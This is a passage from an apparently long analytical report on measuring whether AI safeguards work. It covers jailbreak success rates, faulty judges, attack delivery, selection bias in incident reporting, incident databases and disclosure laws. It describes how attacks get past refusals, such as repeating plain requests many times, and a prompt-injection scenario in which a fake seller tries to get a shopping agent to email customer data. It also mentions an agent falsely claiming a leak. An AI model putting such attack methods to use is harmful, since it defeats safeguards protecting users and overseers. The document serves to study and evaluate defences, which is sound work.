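The last row uses the attacks from Sharma and colleagues. The model without classifiers refused only 14 percent of them. When a model nearly always refuses an attack without a safeguard, a blocked attack is almost no evidence that the safeguard works.

A safeguard that does nothing can easily get the credit when the model already resists harmful requests on its own. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, once each and without a jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small, older model that anyone can download. None of the attempts succeeded by any of three judging methods. A company that had put a useless classifier in front of this model could have truthfully reported that all 50 requests failed.

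Other attacks fail because they never reach the model. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks on AI agents and deliver them. They point out that when a service finds no violation, the agent may have resisted the attack or the service may have failed to test the weakness, so delivery failures and timeouts do not by themselves show that the agent resisted. If 40 of 100 attacks time out before reaching the agent and 6 of the other 60 succeed, the agent failed against 10 percent of the attacks it faced, not 6 percent.

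The benchmark has 46 attack scenarios in 10 real applications, each with a program that checks what actually happened. In one scenario, the attacker poses as a seller and tries to get a shopping agent to email them a customer's details. The program searches the outgoing emails for real customer data and does not rely on the red-teaming service's report. This also guards against false alarms, because an agent can claim to have leaked a secret when it hasn't.

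Some safeguards are supposed to keep an attack from reaching the model, so the log has to record whether a classifier blocked the attack or it failed to arrive for another reason. A slow classifier could also stop attacks by accident, if its checks delay an agent so much that the task times out. A tester can check for this with a sham safeguard that sits in the same place and adds the same delay but lets everything through. If attacks fail as often with the sham as with the real classifier, the classifier's judgments aren't stopping them.

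### Incidents that fall after a new safeguard

Regression to the mean can make a useless safeguard look effective, because developers often add safeguards after a bad month. Suppose a developer averages 10 confirmed incidents a month, with only random variation. Under the Poisson distribution, about one month in 20 will have 16 or more. If the developer adds a useless safeguard after such a month, the expected number for the next month is still 10, a drop of more than a third, and the next month has a 95 percent chance of having fewer than 16.

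Comparing the new month with the long-run average of 10 solves this problem, but only if nothing else has changed. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a retrained classifier, the model had been offline for more than two weeks. If jailbreak reports had then fallen, the reason could have been the classifier, or that some attackers had moved to other models in the meantime.

Both problems disappear if the developer gives the new safeguard to a random subset of its users, as in the screening method, because users with and without the safeguard then go through the same spike and the same outside changes.

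A safeguard can also reduce misuse because people believe it works. A fake security camera may deter a burglar even though it records nothing, and the announcement of a new classifier may deter someone who was thinking of asking a chatbot about poisons. This is the closest parallel to the medical placebo effect. The reduction in harm is real, but it comes from the announcement, so a report that credits the classifier's ability to detect dangerous requests is mistaken.

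To separate the two, a developer would have to vary what users believe independently of what the system does. Psychologists call this a balanced placebo design. With invented numbers of incidents per million conversations, the results might look like this:

| | Classifier off | Classifier on |
|---|---|---|
| Users not told of a classifier | 100 | 40 |
| Users told of a classifier | 80 | 32 |

If the belief that a classifier is running prevents 20 percent of incidents, and the classifier itself prevents 60 percent of the rest, a company that announces the classifier and switches it on at the same time would see incidents drop by 68 percent. The company might credit the whole drop to the classifier, but the announcement would still reduce incidents by 20 percent if the classifier were broken.

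Few developers would run this whole experiment, because it involves telling some users about a safeguard that does not exist. The size of the effect is therefore hard to establish for AI safeguards. Even its direction is uncertain, because an announcement may attract people who enjoy breaking safeguards. Deterrence also depends on people not testing whether the safeguard is real. A replay test cannot measure deterrence, because the attacker in the recorded conversation had already decided to attack.

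### Jailbreaks that add nothing to asking

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been met in a test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that these rates often cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. One of their examples is Chu and colleagues' evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues first sent each model the 160 supposedly forbidden requests without any jailbreak. Between 31 percent (for Llama 2) and 52 percent (for Vicuna) of the requests already counted as successes.

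A worthless technique, such as adding a space to the end of each request, would have had a success rate of around 31 percent on Llama 2. Part of the reason is that many of the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues reported success rates of over 80 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category, but those rates are poor evidence that jailbreaks defeat the policy.

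An attack can also look effective because the attacker tried many times. If K independent tries each have probability p of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for a rival. They generated 392 answers to each request with their method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer with the rival method. If each answer had a 1 percent chance of success, 392 answers would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

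Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending the 160 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 percent on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60 percent. They caution that the 83 and 88 percent figures are not directly comparable because the judges were not identical, though they expected the two judges to agree on most answers. Since many of the requests were harmless, neither figure measures how often the model gave dangerous help.

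Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 requests that were more clearly harmful. Llama 2 had answered none of them on a single try. When they made each request 100 times at an ordinary setting, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase. A trained classifier found at least one success for 80 percent of the requests, and a stricter judge for 50 percent. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42 percent.

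If the lower figures are about right, a patient person with no technique could get answers to nearly half of these requests. That is a weakness in the model's refusal training, and a tester who stopped after one refusal would have missed it. But a jailbreak that succeeds on half the requests within 100 tries should get no credit, because repeating the unmodified request works about as often. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the unmodified request with the same settings and as many tries as the attack gets. They tested only small models, and this experiment used just one of them, so the percentages may be very different for current commercial systems.

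### False jailbreaks from a faulty judge

The four figures from 42 to 100 percent describe the same set of answers, so most of the difference between them comes from the judge. In this research, a judge is usually a program, such as one that searches for refusal phrases or a language model that grades each answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. For one try per request,

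expected measured success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the attack never works, α is zero and every apparent success is a false positive. With a false positive rate of 2 percent, 1,000 failed attempts will produce 20 false jailbreaks on average. Someone could publish any of the 20 in good faith, and readers who never heard about the other 980 attempts would have no reason to doubt it.

Repeated tries make a judge more likely to wrongly count a goal as met. If a judge wrongly passes 2 percent of failed answers, its errors are independent, and a goal counts as met when any of 100 answers passes, the judge will count about 87 percent of unmet goals as met (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

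A false positive rate of 2 percent also matters a lot when real successes are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the judge catches 90 percent of real successes, only about 4 percent of the answers it flags will be real jailbreaks. An expert should therefore check the flagged answers before anyone publishes them.

Judges can also make one model look safer than another. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of each system's answers, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. This happens if, for instance, the judge's true and false positive rates are 90 and 30 percent on one system and 76 and 16 percent on the other. The researchers also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

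The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion about an attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested one family of attacks on 150 combinations of model and request, using three models. It succeeded in 96.0 percent of them when judged by a search for refusal phrases, the highest rate of eight attacks, but in only 2.7 percent under a stricter judge, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely restated the request, neither refusing nor helping.

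Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automated judges with people. Five paid labellers scored 1,361 answers for how far the jailbreak had succeeded, on a scale converted to 0 to 1. A judge that searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than the labellers did on average. Of the six other existing judges, four also scored too high, by 0.15 to 0.35, one was close to the human scores, and one scored 0.16 too low. Judges can therefore miss real jailbreaks, so a low success rate needs checking too.

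If the error rates are known, anyone can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With a measured rate of 5 percent, a false positive rate of 2 percent and a true positive rate of 90 percent, α is about 3.4 percent. The judge's error rates have to be measured on the same model and the same kind of attack, since both affect how often the judge is wrong.

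A person looking at a screenshot is also a judge, and will have a high false positive rate if they cannot tell working instructions from plausible nonsense. Knowing which answers came from an exciting new jailbreak may raise that rate further. Blinding the judge to the source of each answer removes this bias.

### Answers that look dangerous but are useless

Even when a model is correctly judged to have complied, its answer may be useless, and an excerpt may not show this. Souly and colleagues reran a jailbreak for which Yong and colleagues had claimed a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4. The published example was cut off partway and seemed to contain instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues read the full answers from their own run, they found them mostly empty or incoherent, with no usable information on explosives.

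Researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, and ran two experiments to separate ability from willingness. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to requests sent to Dolphin, a model retrained not to refuse. Since Dolphin was willing to answer anyway, any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse.

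Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. It is hard to grade a bomb recipe, so they used mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse these questions, applied eight jailbreaks, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model, which had never learned to refuse. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

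jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the model gives. For one jailbreak, the tax reached 91 percent on school mathematics problems. The original model had solved about 94 percent of them, so the jailbroken model solved only about 8 percent of the problems it did not refuse.

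Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict the size of the reduction. Reversing the refusal restored the models' accuracy, which suggests that learning to refuse had not damaged them. Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to seem to be about crimes, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training would make it refuse them. Some jailbreaks got answers more than 99 percent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 percent compared with accuracy on problems reworded to be about things like unicorns.

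The strongest models now appear to keep most of their ability when jailbroken, although in 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that a jailbroken answer was much worse than what the model could do. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost only 7.7 percent. With the strongest known attack on Anthropic's classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost 2 percent.

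Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models. The two studies used different models and attacks. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, and the rewrite can garble the question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which may explain part of the difference.

The researchers work at Anthropic and tested only Claude models, on harmless multiple-choice questions, and they assume that the results carry over to harmful requests. The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40 percent in a preliminary test on an agent task. Still, they recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers when arguing that the model is safe. This seems right, because the degradation would give less protection with each more capable model.

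### Controls that a lone reporter can supply

Each placebo-like condition has a control that removes or at least exposes it. An outsider working with a commercial chatbot can run some of these controls easily but cannot run others.

| Placebo-like condition | Control | Can a lone reporter supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model would have refused anyway | The same attack with the safeguard off | No, unless anyone can download the model |
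| The attack never reached the model | A delivery log | Only in part |
| The safeguard's delay stopped the attack | A sham safeguard with the same delay | No |
| Incidents fell after a spike, or something else changed | A randomly chosen group without the new safeguard | No |
| Attackers believed in the safeguard | An announced sham safeguard | No |
| The model answers the plain request | The unmodified prompt, with the same settings and number of tries | Yes |
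| The judge miscounted | A blinded judge whose error rates someone has measured | Yes, with help |
| The answer is useless | An unguarded model's answer as a yardstick | Rarely, but there is a substitute |

The unmodified prompt is the easiest control to run and probably the most useful one for a jailbreak report. Suppose the reporter's technique gets an answer in 8 of 10 tries and the unmodified prompt gets one in only 1 of 10. If the technique made no difference, the results would favour it by at least that much only about 0.3 percent of the time. The test takes 20 requests. As in a replay, the reporter should mix the two kinds of request and use the same version of the model for both.

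The reporter can then remove the prompts, shuffle the answers and have someone who knows the subject judge them. Blinding may be imperfect, because some jailbreaks change the style of an answer, but it is still better than letting the person who found the jailbreak decide whether it worked.

Very few people have access to an unguarded version of a commercial model. The reporter can instead apply the jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and compare the results with the model's answers to the same questions without the jailbreak. This needs no special access and produces nothing dangerous. A large drop in accuracy would be a reason to doubt that the jailbreak gives real help with harmful tasks, but not proof that it doesn't.

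The controls a lone reporter cannot supply are mainly those needed to show that a safeguard worked. An outsider can therefore make a good case that a jailbreak succeeded, but can rarely show that a particular classifier stopped one. A developer can switch off its own classifier for a test, so when it announces a blocked attack, readers can fairly ask what happened when it ran the same attack with the classifier off.

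## Selection effects: which successes and failures get reported

A reporter who runs the right controls can show that one attack worked, but not how many other attacks failed or how many succeeded without anyone hearing about them. Readers see only the events that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and those may differ from the rest.

### From an event to a reader

Readers hear of an event only if someone notices it, records it and discloses it, and a journalist or database editor then picks it up. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel and points out that the biases at its stages multiply. If noticing, recording, disclosure and pickup each lose half of the events that reach them, readers hear of about 6 percent of events.

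Attackers influence the first step because they choose their targets. A popular model will have more failures than an obscure one with an identical safeguard, and a safeguard that nobody attacks will have none.

An attacker who gets dangerous help usually knows it, but the developer may not. OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its agent had got into the Medicare portal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That study covered production incidents in general, so the share for safeguard failures could be quite different. The problem may be worse with agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies that deploy them might not be able to see their downstream effects.

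Blocked attacks are also hard to notice because the person an attack would have harmed never learns of it, and most users never trigger the safeguard. The users most likely to complain about a block are those whose harmless requests it stopped.

People can also notice an event and misjudge its cause. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients were taking the drug attributed five deaths to it. Three of those patients had been taking a placebo, according to *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*.

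Which successes and failures are recorded depends on what the developer logs. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging conversations raises privacy concerns, and that a company deploying an AI system may not be able to monitor everything users enter. Without a log, the best evidence of a failure may be the attacker's screenshot.

Nearly everyone who could disclose an event has a reason to be selective. An attacker who wants to keep using a method will keep it private, because publishing it invites the developer to fix it. Someone who breaks safeguards for the reputation has a reason to publish. Public jailbreaks are therefore probably better evidence about hobbyists and researchers than about criminals. Researchers, however, have little to gain from a paper about techniques that failed. Medical researchers also leave out unwelcome results. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a survey of trial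 reports in six leading journals, in which 27.1 percent of articles gave no information on severe adverse events.

Developers may fix a flaw quietly, disclose it late or never mention it, but they have good reason to announce an attack they blocked. As a result, the public hears about the successful attacks that attackers choose to publish and the blocked ones that developers choose to announce.

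Finally, the news media favour some stories over others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims, such as a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States. They expect databases to miss slow or diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country where no journalist looks into it.

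### Two safeguards with one report each

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

expected reports = attempts × failure rate × share of failures reported

Very different safeguards can produce the same number, as in this invented example:

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
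| Share of failures reported | 1% | 10% |
| Expected reports | 1 | 1 |

An attempt against safeguard B is 100 times as likely to succeed as one against safeguard A, but A has let through ten times as many attacks, so someone worried about total harm might be more concerned about A. A reader who knows only that each safeguard has one reported failure cannot detect either difference.

Knowing the number of attempts helps, but it isn't enough. Dividing reported failures by attempts gives one in 10 million for A and one in 10,000 for B, which makes A look 1,000 times as reliable. This overstates A's advantage tenfold, because B's failures are ten times as likely to become public.

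### How much a first report reveals

Now suppose there is only one safeguard, and a reader wants to know whether it fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in 100,000. To keep things simple, assume that every failure becomes public. As with repeated jailbreak tries, the chance of at least one failure in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the failure rate. The table gives this chance for both rates, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher one:

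| Attempts | If it fails 1 in 1,000 | If it fails 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 64 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 1.00 |

After 1,000 attempts, a failure is strong evidence for the higher rate. After a million, at least one failure is almost certain at either rate, so learning that one occurred doesn't help us choose between them.

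Claude Fable 5 was probably closer to the bottom of this table when the first screenshots appeared. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people used the model. If one in 1,000 of 100 million users had tried a single attack, there would have been 100,000 attempts, and even the better safeguard would more likely than not have failed at least once. Readers should therefore expect a popular model to be "jailbroken within days" under a wide range of failure rates.

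The number of attempts before the first failure is much more informative, but outsiders seldom know it. In this example, a first failure favours the higher rate if it comes within about 4,650 attempts and the lower rate if it comes later. A first failure on attempt 20,000 would favour the lower rate by about 4 million to one.

A first report of failure is more informative when failures are under-reported. If only 1 percent of failures become public, a million attempts produce as many reports as 10,000 attempts would with full reporting, and the likelihood ratio of a first report rises from 1.00 to 10.5. To use this ratio, however, a reader would have to know the number of attempts and the share of failures reported, and that share would have to be the same whichever failure rate is true.

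### Existence claims and silence

Selective reporting does not weaken a confirmed report as evidence that a safeguard can fail. If the safeguard never failed, people would have no real failures to report, however eager they were to publish them. Mistaken or fraudulent reports can also spread, so someone still has to confirm each report.

Anyone who reproduces an attack to estimate its success rate should leave out the original success. Suppose an attack works 5 percent of the time and 20 people each try it once. On average, one of them succeeds, and that person can truthfully report that it worked on the first try. A hundred new runs would give a success rate close to 5 percent. Including the original run would bias the estimate upward, since people heard about it only because it succeeded.

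An absence of reported failures is stronger evidence that a safeguard works when more people test it and more of them report the failures they find. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts. If every failure becomes public, the chance of hearing of none after 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, so hearing of none would be overwhelming evidence that the safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If only 1 percent of failures become public, the chance of hearing of none is about 90 percent, and this would favour a perfect safeguard over this one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

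The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's statement that its wider review of Fable 5 usage found no dangerous bypass. If the review had a 90 percent chance of finding a dangerous bypass, then finding none is ten times as likely if none existed as if one did. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the ratio is again about 1.1. Anthropic could make the statement much more informative by planting some known failures in the data and publishing how many the review caught.

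### What AI incident databases contain

Three public databases collect accounts of harm involving AI. Volunteers submit most of the material in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the AIAAIC Repository also accepts public submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and sort news articles.

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also had 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The OECD's software processes articles in a four-day window, so it may record a later article about the same event as a new incident. It also picks up general stories about AI risks that describe no particular event.

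The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on a small number of people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84 percent) came from 123 named contributors. In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), one prolific contributor describes looking for more reports on an incident only until new articles add nothing interesting or time runs out. If a few such contributors took a month off, fewer incidents might be recorded, and AI might appear to have become safer. Richards and colleagues warn that incident data typically reflect people's reporting habits more than actual events.

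Coverage is also uneven between countries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined incidents from AIAAIC and found that 46.9 percent were in the United States, 6.5 percent in the United Kingdom and 5.9 percent in China. Some of the difference may reflect where companies use AI most, but it is hard to believe that China had so few incidents.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AIID. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second bias is much larger, but does not measure this.

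A case study by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how much the databases can miss. Using figures from OpenAI, surveys and web traffic, they estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. They put the number of such conversations at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, they found one individual case in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. The databases mostly record deaths, injuries and lawsuits, so they cannot be expected to list individual conversations, but counting their entries would underestimate how often the safeguards failed by a factor of about a million.

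The estimates also show why the number of attempts matters. Failures rose by two thirds, but conversations in which users sought this kind of support roughly tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. The safeguards therefore seem to have improved. The evidence for this is moderate at best, because it depends on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they estimated a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

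### What companies disclose

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents, combined from the three databases, with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, half involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents.

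Safeguard failures are probably among the better-covered risks. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, a category that includes attacks on AI systems, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. However, almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and a warning that AI products may malfunction doesn't show how often they do. Only 1 percent of incidents led the company to revise its filing to mention what had happened.

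The study started from incidents that were already public, so it could not count those that companies kept to themselves. Counting them might have made the share that companies reported even lower.

Outsiders who find a flaw may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18 percent mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, 3 treated them as eligible reports.

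The companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar problems. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, and OpenAI objected that some flaws cannot be fixed directly. These are sensible reasons for not paying a reward, but they don't justify leaving the reports uncounted as well. Eight companies, including OpenAI, did offer a separate, unpaid way to report AI problems.

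These policies may make the situation look worse than it is. Piao and colleagues collected them up to August 2025 and could not see private programmes. They also note that some companies fix AI vulnerabilities that their policies never mention. For example, the makers of the code editor Cursor had patched such flaws even though their policy did not refer to AI.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 AIID incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of all the companies accepted reports about such problems. The companies may be ignoring harms that people actually suffer, the databases may overrepresent those harms, or both may be partly true. Overrepresentation is possible because misinformation is meant to attract attention, whereas a technical flaw may stay out of the news if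 the company fixes it quietly or never detects the attacker.

### Under-reporting of drug reactions

Most side effects in medicine go unreported, even after decades of collecting reports. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by closer monitoring with those that people had reported. According to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median under-reporting rate was 94 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent.

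An average under-reporting rate is little use for correcting the count of reactions to a particular drug, because the correction varies so much with the rate. The true number of reactions is about 6 times the number reported if 82 percent go unreported, about 17 times at 94 percent, and 50 times at 98 percent.

Serious reactions do not reliably get reported either:

| Reactions | Share reported |
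|---|---|
| All estimates in Hazell and Shakir's review (median) | 6% |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs, same review (median) | 15% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada | 4% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 71.6% |
| Severe allergic reactions (anaphylaxis) in Australia | 47.5% |

The Canadian and Australian figures come from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The Canadian study covered 674 episodes over six years. If doctors reported only 4 percent of those, we can't assume that someone will report a jailbreak just because it is serious.

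Some gaps in reporting can arise simply because people don't know where to send a report. In Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province, only 10 percent of community pharmacists said they knew of the national centre that collects adverse drug reaction reports, according to *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*.

Drug databases also have distortions with fairly clear counterparts in AI. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes a notoriety effect, in which reports increase once a side effect becomes known, and a Weber effect, in which reports rise just after a drug goes on sale and later decline. If jailbreak reports follow the same pattern, a decline in the months after a model's release may mean only that people have lost interest, and comparing a new model's first month with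 an old model's twentieth would be unfair.

The AI studies have no equivalent of the 94 percent figure. The figure of fewer than 2 percent from Allmendinger and colleagues measures something different, the share of known incidents that companies reported themselves. To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second, more complete count. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions found by active surveillance per 10,000 doses used. An AI developer could have experts search a random sample of its logs for failures, then compare the result with the reports it received over the same period.

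Outsiders without logs could try to estimate the total number of incidents with capture-recapture, a method that epidemiologists borrowed from ecology. Suppose one database lists 100 incidents, another lists 200, and 50 appear in both. The second database contains half of the first one's incidents. If the two are independent, it probably contains about half of all incidents, which makes about 400 in total. But the AI databases draw on many of the same news stories, so they overlap more than independent databases would, and the method would underestimate the total.

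### Reporting duties

Lawmakers have begun to require some reports. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

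These duties will give readers few new case reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of the three laws requires authorities to publish the incidents. The definitions are also narrow. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to escape control. It would not seem to cover a case where a user got past a classifier without harming anyone, and it certainly would not cover a blocked attack.

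A duty to report also cannot reveal incidents that nobody has noticed. It may discourage companies from looking, since a company that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to report. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring a minimum level of monitoring.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory disclosure can help. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which disclosures became less informative. Companies that warned investors about cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but this link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure.

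Getting more reports does not always mean getting more useful ones. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* found that the number of reports in the European database grew after the EU changed its drug-reporting law in 2012, but the increase seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more optimistic about reporting systems for AI. It argues that they can reveal harms regulators had not thought to look for, at fairly low cost, because companies have to act only when an incident occurs.

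### Standard forms

Medicine has a standard for writing case reports, the CARE guideline, which is a 13-item checklist (*Case reports in medical education*). Clinicians, researchers and journal editors developed it in 2011 and 2012 to make case reports more complete and transparent (Barber, Aronson and colleagues, 2022, *CARE guidelines for case reports*).

AI has several competing reporting forms and no agreed standard. Sidhu and colleagues compared drafts from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission asks for the exact product and software version, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. The OECD asks how people were using the system and whether it caused the harm directly or only contributed. CSET asks for more technical documents and more detail about the harm, such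 as whether it can be remedied. Sidhu and colleagues also propose their own template.

A form for judging a safeguard would also need to record which safeguards were on, what each one decided, how many attempts failed before one succeeded, and how often the unmodified request worked. This list draws on earlier sections and does not come from any of the forms. The number of failed attempts is especially useful for correcting for selection, because one success in three tries can produce the same screenshot as one in 3,000.

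Even a good form leaves gaps, because the people filling it in often do not know the answers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and technical details is unavoidable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds that outsiders cannot analyse incidents when developers keep the reports internal. A checklist improves only the reports that people write, and a long form may discourage some people from reporting.

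### Counts of exposure and registers of blocked attempts

Calculating a failure rate requires counting attempts as well as failures. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did so for the test runs behind their incident reports. Counting attempts in public use is much harder. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

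Developers can fill part of this gap because they have logs of what their safeguards blocked. A register of blocked attempts would resemble the near-miss systems of other high-risk industries, which record events that almost caused harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system of this kind. The AIID accepts near misses but can include only those that somebody makes public.

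The reported failure rate would depend heavily on which blocked requests count as stopped attacks. Suppose a classifier stops 9,900 attacks and misses 100, a failure rate of 1 percent. If the developer also counts 90,000 harmless requests that the classifier blocked by mistake, the rate appears to be 0.1 percent. A register should therefore include expert checks on a random sample of the blocked requests.

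Repeated attempts also make a safeguard's failure rate depend on whether one counts attempts or attackers. If one person fails 1,000 times and then succeeds, the safeguard has failed in about 0.1 percent of attempts but against 100 percent of attackers. A register should give both figures, as far as the developer can tell which attempts came from the same person.

The number of blocks also depends on how hard the developer looks for misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the misuse figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish reflect investment in detection and include harms that the companies prevented. A company that doubles its detection effort may ban twice as many accounts while misuse stays the same.

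Attempts that a safeguard missed and nobody reported are the hardest to count, because the system treats them as ordinary traffic. Reviewers can search for them in a random sample of the requests that got through. But if one in 100,000 of those requests is a missed attack, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Language models could do most of the reading, though they might miss some of the same attacks as the classifier. Until someone does such a search, a developer can give only a minimum failure rate for its safeguard, based on the failures it knows about.

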